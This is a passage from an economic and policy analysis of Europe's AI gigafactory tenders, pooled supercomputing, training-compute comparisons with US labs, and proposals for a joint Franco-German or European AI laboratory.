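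The French government also said it would look for partner countries, but their money would not automatically add to France's. If the states' combined payments exceed the EU's, the states can either reduce their shares until the total matches the EU's payment or use the excess to buy extra computing time, in which case State aid rules apply.

France probably needs a gigafactory less than Germany does. Mistral already trains models on its own computers, and private investors are planning several large campuses. The French government sees the scheme mostly as a source of computing power for public services, and €100 million may be enough for that. Germany has no developer like Mistral, and a gigafactory is one of the main goals of its AI policy.

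### Bids that cross borders

Some countries are trying to avoid competing by sharing a project. On 16 November 2026 five companies announced a bid called AI Gigafactory Northern, which would spread one gigafactory across Nordic and Baltic states. The companies are the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

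Nokia's Mikko Hautala promoted the bid by appealing to infrastructure that Europe "can trust". Nscale's part in the bid shows how broadly the scheme interprets European infrastructure. Nscale is British, so it may join the consortium but not coordinate it, and it runs the chips that Microsoft uses at the data centre in Sines.

The Nordic and Baltic countries are well suited to a joint bid because Finland and Denmark are potential hosts in Lot 1, while Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are contributing countries. Several small payments can add up to the required €100 million. The Baltic states also have a choice of partners, since Poland was seeking a joint bid with them in 2025. Joint bids let a country too small to host a gigafactory alone bargain for a share of one.

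Spain and Portugal have also worked on a joint bid. Lockwood lists it at 54 megawatts at first and 179 megawatts later, which would fit the power requirements for a large site. If it wins, only two of the three large sites remain for Germany, Greece and Italy.

EuroHPC's rules treat borders in a peculiar way:

- If a project has several sites in one country, the EU buys computing time only from the largest.
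- If the sites are in different countries, the EU can buy time in each of them. A full-size site and a smaller one share the EU's money in proportion to their chips. In the tender's example, a site with 40,000 chips gets €160 million and one with 10,000 gets €40 million.
- If two countries each have a full-size site, they split the money equally.

A consortium gains EU customers by putting a second site in another country, but not by putting it elsewhere in the same country. A cross-border project can also earn a high impact score by helping several national AI communities. However, the rules limit this spreading by requiring a smaller site to do essential work for a full-size one, such as providing backup, and by counting only full-size sites towards the score for scale.

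### Budgets and deadlines

National budgets have both shaped and delayed the scheme. The regulation requires a state to commit its money before the call opens. In March 2026 the European AI Forum warned that this could shut out countries that had already adopted their budgets for the year.

EuroHPC has since moved the deadline twice. Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October, EuroHPC postponed the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for complex contracts often wait until the last days. But some bids were clearly not ready. Spain's was far behind schedule in September.

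On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. It did so because, as the forum had warned, some governments had still not completed their budget procedures more than three months after the call opened. It also cancelled every draft and finished bid in its system, for both lots, so consortia had to submit them again through new links.

The extension helps France, Poland and the Nordic consortium, which are all in Lot 1, but gives no extra time to Germany, Italy or Spain. It also means further delay for Europe as a whole. The two postponements add twelve weeks for the medium sites. In that time, the world's largest AI data centre will grow by about 30 per cent if its size keeps doubling every seven months. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which now looks difficult for Lot 1.

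### Should Europe build fewer, larger sites?

If all seven first stages were built in one place, Europe would have a site of at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 per cent of the size of Colossus 2. The tender does not require any first stage to exceed 40,000, which is less than 3 per cent of Colossus 2. These percentages are approximate because EuroHPC and Epoch AI count H100-equivalents differently. The difference in size matters most for training, because a developer cannot use seven distant sites with seven operators as one computer.

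Concentration would also reduce the competition for customers. Seven consortia now have to persuade banks at about the same time that they can fill their sites. Ferri Abolhassan, the head of Telekom's IT services arm, told reporters that money, land and even electricity were available, but that the people offering them always ask whether the operator can find enough customers to earn back the investment. Europe has few AI developers that could rent tens of thousands of chips, so several operators may compete for the same ones, or for the same American cloud companies.

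Electricity supply is one argument for spreading the computing capacity across several sites. At full size the seven sites must have a combined capacity of 930 megawatts for computing equipment, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Finding 120 or 150 megawatts in each of seven places is easier than connecting all 930 to one part of the grid, and the opposition to the Fouju campus shows how residents may react to a very large site. However, Höttges said that neither location nor electricity supply was holding back a German gigafactory, even one of several hundred megawatts.

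Several sites are also more resilient than one. If a fire, a cyberattack or an operator's failure shut one down, the others would keep running, which matters if hospitals and public authorities depend on them. Much of the early public purchase will be finished models and services, which do not need one enormous site. Researchers and companies could also choose between suppliers.

Advocates of concentration have the most difficulty answering the objection that up to 17 governments would have to agree to pay for a site in another country. France's pledge applies only to a project in France, and all the states in Lot 2 want to host. Eight states have agreed to contribute without being potential hosts, but only for medium sites. Older European projects faced the same difficulty and often gave each country work in proportion to its payments.

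A single large site might therefore have received less public money than seven smaller ones. The realistic alternative was probably three or four large sites, close to the Commission's first plan. The EU's €1 billion would have covered these at €200 million each, with money left for bigger first stages. This would have been better for developers that train very large models, but more governments would have received nothing.

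Private money could still produce a larger site. If AION builds all 288,000 of its planned H100-equivalents, it will have more computing capacity than the minimum first stages of all seven gigafactories combined. The size of Europe's largest shared site may depend more on one consortium's investors than on how the EU divides its money.

EuroHPC's rules make it difficult to concentrate public money later. The EU cannot pay a site more than the maximum for its lot, even if the site fills up quickly and others struggle. Bids that pass the quality threshold but do not win go on a reserve list for at least a year. If more EU money becomes available during that time, EuroHPC will offer a contract to the next project on the list, so the extra money would fund an eighth site before it expanded an existing one.

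## Could a developer train a frontier model on the pooled computers?

Europe's shared computers are large enough to train a model near the open-weight frontier, but not one that matches the best closed models. Three months on all of JUPITER would provide more than twice the computing power that Mistral probably used for Large 4. However, the American sites at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 could do eight to fifteen times as much computing as a full-size gigafactory in the same time, and public users will get only part of a gigafactory.

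### How large a run could each site handle?

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how efficiently the run uses them and how long it lasts. Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second, the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, and it lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. JUPITER, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents, could then carry out:

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.5×10^25 FLOP

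The same calculation gives the other results:

| Computers | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one SPRIND team could rent | 4,900 | 1.5×10^25 | 3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7.5×10^25 | 15% |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 | 25% |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 2.3×10^26 | 47% |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3.1×10^26 | 62% |
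| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 2.5×10^27 | 5 times |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 4.6×10^27 | 9 times |

The SPRIND figure assumes that a team wins every stage and spends its whole €26.5 million on computing at €2.50 per chip-hour. That would buy 10.6 million chip-hours and leave nothing for salaries.

No shared European site could train a model to match Grok 4 in 90 days. A large gigafactory would need almost five months at full size, or a year with only its first stage. JUPITER would need about 20 months.

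Grok 4 is also an old point of comparison. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run, but xAI released it in July 2025, and the leading labs publish little about the size of their newer runs. If the record had grown fivefold a year since then, it would now be about 5×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could reach that in three months only if it were used for nothing else, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, a quarter of Colossus 2 could exceed 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times what a full-size large gigafactory could do.

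The results depend heavily on the 90-day length of the training run. A nine-month run would triple every figure for the European sites, and developers have been training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to their longer duration. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods it had at the start, so a competitor that begins six months later with better ones may finish first.

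The figures for the planned sites may also be too high. EuroHPC counts fast 4-bit arithmetic when it calculates H100-equivalents, and this helps more with running models than with training them. A site that just meets the minimum could therefore train models more slowly than 100,000 real H100s.

### How much could public buyers give to one project?

At best, the public buyers would hold 34 per cent of the computing time at a full-size large site, equivalent to 34,000 H100s. That share could carry out about 1.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their actual share will probably be smaller.

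Phase 1 gives a more realistic estimate. At €2 an hour, the public buyers would get 200 million H100-equivalent hours at a large site over five years, including 120 million for building models. If they spread those 120 million hours evenly over the five years, they could run about 2,700 H100-equivalents continuously. In 90 days, these would perform only 8.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half of the compute used to train GPT-4.

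The buyers could instead save their hours for a single large run. Using all 40,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would take 86 million hours, so they could do this once in five years and still have 34 million hours left for other developers. But the consortium would have to move all its commercial customers off the site for three months, and the tender requires only its best efforts. A bank or cloud company that rents chips by the year would be unlikely to agree to the interruption.

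At the same price, phase 1 would buy about 560 million hours for building models across all seven sites. These hours would provide about 8×10^26 FLOP over five years, enough for one and a half training runs the size of Grok 4's. The EU would control half of these hours, and national governments the other half.

### Where does the AI Act's threshold lie?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these.

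Crossing this threshold takes little computing power. About 3,200 H100-equivalents could do it in 90 days, and all of JUPITER could do it in 12. A SPRIND team that spent all its prize money on one training run would also cross it.

The threshold was a reasonable sign of a frontier model when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. By 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above the threshold and 22 more that might be. Mistral was the only EU company on the list of 33, with its first Large model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP and Large 2 at 2.1×10^25.

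When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores, and in its checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore be on either side of it, but Grok 4 is well above it, at about 50 times the threshold. A European project that announces a model above 10^25 FLOP will have taken on new legal duties, but it may still be years behind the frontier.

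### How far ahead are the leading labs?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A large gigafactory at its minimum full size would therefore have about as much computing power as OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2023.

The other leading labs are not far behind OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million. These estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

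In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than three times the planned minimum of 600,000 for all seven gigafactories.

Electricity use shows the same gap without the problem of comparing chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at New Carlisle and 946 at Colossus 2. A large gigafactory must reach 150 megawatts at full size, and EuroHPC JU suggests 20 to 50 megawatts for its first stage.

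Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, already has 81,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a full-size medium gigafactory needs. It uses Huawei's own chips and cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The market will have changed by the time the European sites open. If EuroHPC chooses the winners in 2027 and building takes up to 18 months, the first gigafactories should open around the second half of 2028. They will probably not reach full size before 2029.

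By then, single sites elsewhere will be much larger. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The first stage of a large gigafactory would be about 1 per cent of that size. Even the Portuguese site that serves Microsoft should have almost twelve times the first stage's computing power about a year before that stage opens.

Construction plans can slip in both America and Europe. Training methods improve, so a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP in 2028 should produce a better model than the same size run would today. That would help European developers offer useful products, but the leading labs will improve too.

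### How does the money compare?

Under the EU's plan, gigafactories would receive €30 billion of public and private money. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion (€780 billion) in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The EU's total is about 4 per cent of that.

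This comparison is only rough, because Anthropic's commitments run over many years and much of the computing power will serve paying customers rather than train models. Anthropic must also earn or raise the money to meet its commitments, and most of the EU's €30 billion is not yet committed.

Actual spending is a fairer measure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate of almost $40 billion a year, it would spend the EU scheme's entire €30 billion in about ten months, the €10 billion of planned public money in three and a half months, and the roughly €2 billion for phase 1 in about three weeks.

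Pooling in its present form therefore cannot finance a European company on the scale of Anthropic. It might help a company aiming for Mistral's present position, for which a few hundred million euros' worth of free or cheap computing would be a large contribution. The results so far suggest that public users have received much less.

### What have developers trained on EuroHPC's machines?

The Commission opened its first competition for model builders, the Large AI Grand Challenge, in November 2023. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* reports that the Commission announced the four winners on 26 June 2024. They beat 90 other proposals. The winners were Lingua Custodia, a French company that processes financial documents; Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company; Tilde, a Latvian language technology company; and Textgain, a Belgian text analysis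 company.

The winners shared €1 million and a year's access to two EuroHPC supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. LUMI's announcement gives the total as 8 million hours, while The Next Web gives 8.8 million. That sounds like a lot, but chips in these machines perform only about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. If each hour refers to one chip, and the runs achieved 40 per cent of peak speed, the whole award was worth:

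8.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.33×10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4×10^24 FLOP

Each winner would have had about 10^24 FLOP, or one-twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which had come out 15 months earlier. Each winner's €250,000 cash prize would have paid a few engineers for a year. With these awards, the winners could build good specialised models but not frontier ones.

Tilde used its time on LUMI to train TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, which it released in September 2025. Unbabel worked with several universities on EuroLLM, a family of models that cover all the EU's official languages. According to EuroLLM's technical report, the team trained the 9-billion-parameter version with 400 H100 chips on MareNostrum 5, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Barcelona. If the chips ran at 40 per cent efficiency, that run would have taken about 150,000 chip-hours.

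Domyn, an Italian company that develops models for banks, governments and other regulated customers, is a more recent user. It trained Domyn Edge on Leonardo and released it on 20 October 2026 (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*). The same method gives an estimate of roughly 700,000 chip-hours on Leonardo for the run.

The rule of six operations per parameter for each token allows a comparison with the largest known run at each model's release:

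| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Largest known run at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2×10^23 | 230 times larger |
| TildeOpen (2025) | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 4×10^23 | 1,400 times larger |
| Domyn Edge (2026) | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3×10^23 | 1,600 times larger |

None of the three used nearly as much computing power as the frontier models of its day, and the gap has grown. Not all the developers were aiming for the frontier. A small model is cheap to run, and one built for Latvian or Maltese may serve its users better than a much larger model trained mostly on English. EuroLLM's developers called their model the leading open European one of its size, which is a worthwhile achievement but much easier than matching a frontier model.

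OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European companies and research institutions, is working on a larger scale. It publishes its data and code as well as its models. It describes a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude and a later training run for a 32-billion-parameter model. Its engineers have used computers in Finland, Spain, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands.

Even the larger model will probably be far from the frontier. If it uses all its parameters for each token and is trained on 27 trillion tokens, as many as Germany's Soofi S, the run will take about 5×10^24 FLOP. That is half of the AI Act's threshold and 1 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

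Of the developers known to have used EuroHPC's machines, Mistral has come closest to the frontier, but it used them only for some of its early work in 2023.

This record has more to do with how EuroHPC divides its computers among users than with how powerful they are. A developer with all of JUPITER could match GPT-4's training run in less than a month, but no user gets the whole machine for that long.

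### Can EUROPA do better?

In February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC launched a newer competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to produce a frontier model. The Commission planned to pick only one winner. Entrants had to propose a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, designed to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

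On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn whose members include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium is to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

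The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, as The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports. What this is worth depends on the total. Suppose all of EuroHPC's supercomputers together have twice JUPITER's capacity, or 48,000 H100-equivalents. The winner would then get 1,200 of them for a year:

1,200 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.5×10^25 FLOP

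That is several times what the winners of the first competition received together. It is a little less than the estimate for GPT-4, half of the rough estimate for Mistral's Large 4 and 3 per cent of Grok 4's total. If EuroHPC's capacity were four times JUPITER's, the prize would provide about as much computing as Mistral used for Large 4. By these estimates, the consortium would need much more computing to train a state-of-the-art model, although heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reported that the award would give it the resources it needed.

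The target of 400 billion parameters is a poor test of a frontier model. The Commission described this size as typical of the world's most advanced systems, but Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. The organisers also encouraged a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Large 4 does. A developer can give such a model a large total number of parameters without using much computing power to train it.

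EUROPA's planned model is to have about 500 billion parameters, according to 葉. If it used 5 per cent of them for each token, as Large 4 does, and trained on 27 trillion tokens, training would take about 4×10^24 FLOP, well within the estimated prize. If it used all 500 billion and trained on only 10 trillion tokens, training would take 3×10^25 FLOP, about twice the estimated prize. Both versions would meet the competition's size requirement.

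Domyn also has its own supercomputer, Colosseum, which it built in southern Italy with Nvidia and the equipment maker Vertiv. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that it has close to 6,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. By the method used for Mistral's chips, Colosseum could carry out about 4.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the estimated compute from a full year of the prize.

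If Domyn uses both for EUROPA, it could train a model on the scale of Large 4 or somewhat larger. The project would be a serious attempt to match the best open-weight models, but not the best closed ones. However, most of the computing power would come from Domyn's private machine, so the project would be weak evidence that pooling had created a new frontier developer.

The consortium plans to release the model in 2027 and has no results to judge yet. Domyn's earlier work is only limited evidence that the new model will perform well. The company compared its larger existing model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two American models from 2024, and Stanciuc notes that outsiders have not reproduced the comparison.

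### What does computing time leave out?

A developer needs far more computing power than its final training run uses, and Epoch AI has seen this pattern at labs besides OpenAI. If a European company rented an entire full-size large gigafactory and divided it between customers, experiments and training as OpenAI does, it would have fewer than 25,000 H100-equivalents left for final runs, which is about the size of JUPITER.

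Free computing time is poorly suited to experiments. Researchers often choose their next test after seeing the result of the last one, so they need chips at short notice for months or years. A competition that grants a fixed amount of computing time over a year is better suited to a training run whose design is already settled.

Once the model is finished, its developer needs chips to serve customers. Open-weight developers may need fewer, because users can download the model and run it themselves, but they also give up some of the income that would pay for the next model.

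Staff are just as important. OpenEuroLLM's account of its work describes how engineers prepare the data, test smaller models, spread the training across many chips and watch the run for signs of trouble. They must step in when the model's errors start to rise. Engineers who work across five supercomputers also have to adapt the software to different machines, which a lab with its own single cluster can avoid.

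Few people in Europe have trained a large model, and public projects partly depend on the same people. Fraunhofer's IAIS institute, for example, belongs to both OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA. The number of experienced teams would not grow in proportion to computing time, although each training run gives some new people experience.

Training data is particularly hard to find for many European languages. The internet contains far more English than Estonian or Irish, so developers of multilingual models have to find, clean and sometimes generate text. OpenEuroLLM has a separate project for synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model writes for training. Generating this text takes computing power before the main training run begins.

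A developer would also need funding for everything except the chips. Domyn's latest financing came to about $1.1 billion, some 90 per cent of it debt. Stanciuc argues that companies borrow like this to buy hardware, not to hire researchers, and that lenders will finance a data centre on terms no venture fund would offer for a model. Mistral's bank loan for its French site fits this pattern.

An established developer can already borrow money for chips, which weakens the case for pooling as a way to create frontier companies. It cannot easily borrow the money to run at a loss for years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection in late 2025 was a loss for that year of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Pooling is more useful to universities and young companies that have no income to borrow against, but they are the furthest from being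 able to build and sell a frontier model.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, believes that Europe has the technical resources and industrial knowledge to develop advanced AI. He says the two obstacles are raising more investment and persuading European companies to use European systems. Free supercomputer time can reduce the investment a developer needs, but it does not bring in customers.

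## Would France and Germany merge their efforts into one European lab?

France and Germany are setting up a joint AI laboratory that adds to their national programmes rather than replacing them. On 2 December 2026 they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, the partners are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create the laboratory. A full merger would go much further, bringing Mistral, SPRIND's teams and the public research projects under one management.

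### Sharing computers or sharing a developer

Under the gigafactory scheme, countries share only computers, so each user still decides what to train, keeps the resulting model and competes with the other users. If they shared a developer, one management would choose the design, the data and the release date, and one organisation would control the finished model.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for both the EU's gigafactory partnership and a single research centre. Von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" because it would help all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", to develop very large models, as quoted in the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, object to this use of the name in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing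 with words* and want a single pan-European research centre. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises their argument, adds that spreading computers around Europe is not enough without researchers and long-term public money in the same place.

The real CERN lies somewhere between the two. It owns the particle accelerator, but most of the physicists who run the experiments work for universities and national institutes. Germany also kept its own accelerator centre, DESY in Hamburg. Even an AI lab that copied CERN faithfully would therefore not require France or Germany to close any of their own labs.

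### What the main proposals would create

| Proposal | Money | Organisation | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI moonshot (CAIRNE and euRobotics) | €100 billion of public money, 2024–2029 | A central facility on the CERN model | Continue as centres linked to the hub |
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | €30–35 billion over three years for computing | A new institution that develops its own models | Continue alongside it |
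| "Airbus for AI" | No agreed sum | A company that national firms own together | Merge or specialise |
| EFAI | Public computing capacity and private investment | A laboratory backed by seven states and the Commission | Continue alongside it |
| RAISE | €107 million pilot, plus €600 million for gigafactory access | A virtual institute | Continue as its members |

The most expensive proposal is the AI moonshot that CAIRNE, then called CLAIRE, put forward in 2023 with the robotics association euRobotics. AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI moonshot proposal* (2023) describes a hub for a broad network of existing AI centres. euRobotics estimated the cost at €16.7 billion a year, twelve times CERN's budget, and wanted Britain to contribute.

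The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has worked out a cheaper plan. Its paper *CERN for AI* proposes an institution whose main task would be trustworthy AI, pursued through several lines of research at once. Its governance would balance quick decisions with democratic oversight. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) developed the idea into an institutional blueprint.

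Under this plan, if half of €30 billion went on chips at the €52,000 each that Mistral paid, the institution would have about 290,000 of them, equal to roughly 720,000 H100s. That is more computing power than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, but less than half of what OpenAI used. Anthropic's spending on computing has since reached almost $40 billion a year. The think tank's plan would spend about a third of that each year, and the moonshot just under half.

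The "Airbus for AI" is more of a slogan than a plan. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, made the comparison in the late 2010s, and politicians have repeated it since. Bundesbank (2026) compares Europe's lag in technology with the one Airbus overcame in aircraft, and estimates that Europe imports 80 per cent of its IT infrastructure and technology. Taken literally, the idea would require national companies to become shareholders in a joint manufacturer and stop selling competing products. It is the only proposal in the table that would clearly merge existing developers.

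EFAI is the only joint laboratory that governments have launched. It grew out of a Franco-German announcement in November 2025 and very probably continues the plan then known as the European Frontier AI Initiative. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that 30 leading researchers had backed that plan by January and that the founders intended to launch in late March. The launch came about eight months later than planned.

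MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes the planned laboratory as a non-profit. Its early priorities included AI agents, world models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* quotes the founders' ambition to make it the world's "best funded non-profit" of its kind. The founders intended it to develop promising projects and hand them over once "private capital can take over". EFAI could therefore produce new companies rather than remain a single developer.

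The Commission also uses the name Frontier AI Initiative for a wider policy, which OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes as an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance. Its forum of more than 100 experts first met in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), the experts gave priority to market conditions, above all computing and energy. Some also wanted public money for selected high-risk projects, spread across current methods and alternatives. This advice would fit several competing laboratories at least as well as one.

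RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the least centralised of the joint plans. The Commission and the Danish presidency of the Council launched it in November 2025 to bring together computing, data, researchers and funding. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* calls it a "virtual institute". According to CORDIS's *Apply AI*, one part of the pilot funds a consortium of leading AI research institutions, which must already have their own legal structure and facilities. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a €17 million budget for that part.

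At €2 an hour, the €600 million for gigafactory access would run about 6,800 H100-equivalents for five years, which is useful for scientists but too little for a frontier laboratory. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, RAISE's long-term governance is still to be settled under the 2028–2034 budget. In June 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and the Commission was looking for members for RAISE's academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI.

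These plans differ greatly in who would own the models. An Airbus-style company would own its models, and its shareholders would take the profits. RAISE's grants follow the EU's ordinary research rules, under which the institute that produces a result owns it. A treaty organisation like CERN would probably hold the models and give its members rights to use them. Ownership is harder to settle for EFAI, because public computers and private money will both have contributed to whatever it hands over. The Centre for Future Generations warned before the launch that the laboratory would have to manage intellectual property carefully.

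### The case for one laboratory

Scale is the main reason to merge. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year and, citing Epoch AI, expects that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will train such models from 2027. European laboratories that lack such a budget individually might reach it together.

However, a merger increases a laboratory's budget only once, and the cost keeps rising. If *n* laboratories with equal budgets merged, the time they gained on the rising cost would be:

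12 months × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(3.5)

This comes to between six and seven months for two laboratories and about 19 months for seven laboratories. After that, the merged laboratory would need as much new money as any other developer to keep up. Merging helps most if the larger first model brings in customers or investors who pay for the next one.

Talent may be a better reason to merge than money. Separate laboratories compete for the few Europeans who have trained a large model. One large laboratory could also offer researchers the computing power that now draws many of them to American companies.

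A single laboratory could also have a single security standard. Several laboratories would each need to protect their models from theft, and if they shared their work, a thief would only have to break into the least secure one. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations wants the joint laboratory to do the most sensitive research in-house.

The desire for a dependable supplier also favours concentrating efforts in one lab. Kaufmann (2026) reported in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to shut foreign users out of its strongest models. If Europe mainly wants protection against such an order, one strong lab would serve it better than three weak ones.

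### The case against

European institutions can be slow even when they agree. An eight-month delay matters little for a particle accelerator, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. The Centre for Future Generations, which supports a joint laboratory, wants it to avoid making decisions by consensus. Governments would find that difficult to accept, because each would be paying for a laboratory that could overrule it.

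A single laboratory would also have to choose between research ideas that nobody can yet rank. SPRIND instead has ten teams that compete directly and keep full ownership of their work. A joint laboratory could run several internal projects, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, but the same managers would decide when to stop each one, and there would be no European rival whose results could reveal their mistakes.

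A merged lab would be a single point of failure in other ways. A theft could expose all its work at once. A new government in one large member state could withhold that state's contribution, and a failed training run could use up most of a year's computing budget.

The French and German governments can combine their grants and computing time, but Mistral belongs to private shareholders from several countries. At its latest valuation, buying the company would cost more than €21 billion, at least 60 per cent of the think tank's proposed three-year spending on computing. Mistral could join voluntarily, but it would need a good reason to share its best models with competitors. Germany has no company of similar standing to contribute, and Aleph Alpha is about to become part of a Canadian company.

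Industrial interests differ as well. IMT's *Rapport sur l’avancement vers un écosystème européen de l’IA souverain et compétitif*, published by French and German companies and research organisations in April 2026, found that IT providers and telecoms operators compete for the data market in Germany, while telecoms operators and cloud companies are separate in France. A joint supplier might therefore complement Orange in France but compete with Deutsche Telekom in Germany.

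Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives Dialogue* came out of a dialogue that began in January 2025, led by the French embassy in Berlin. Its participants want European companies to work as "one team", but mainly by making their telecoms networks, clouds and local computers work together, which companies can do without a common owner.

Others doubt that Europe needs another institution. Kimmo Koski, who heads Finland's CSC computing centre, argued in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) that the EU should make better use of EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel". CSC would benefit because it hosts a EuroHPC supercomputer, but its staff also know how researchers use one. But EuroHPC provides computers, so a government that wants a shared AI developer would still have to create one.

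### What happened in earlier European projects

Airbus is the clearest case of national manufacturers merging. In the 1960s, French, German and British companies were each struggling to compete with American airliners. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300 together, and their manufacturers formed Airbus Industrie the following year. The British government had left the project, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. Each partner kept its own factories and engineers and built an agreed part of the aircraft.

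The governments lent public money to the joint Airbus aircraft without first banning national airliners. Two of those, Dassault's Mercure in France and the VFW 614 in Germany, sold very badly in the 1970s. The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000, thirty years after Airbus began, and Airbus became a single company a year later. Consolidation worked because the partners had a product to sell, had agreed who made what, and had little prospect of succeeding alone.

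The Franco-German search engine project **Quaero** split into two national programmes. President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced it in 2005. The French side wanted to search images, sound and video, while the Germans were more interested in text and the meaning of documents. Germany left at the end of 2006 and started its own programme, Theseus. The Commission later approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero and €120 million of German aid for Theseus.

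Both programmes supported useful research, but neither produced a rival to Google. Staying together might not have helped much, because Google spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007 alone, several times the total aid the two countries gave both programmes. The split shows that a joint project can easily break up into national ones when the partners agree on which competitor to beat but not on what to build.

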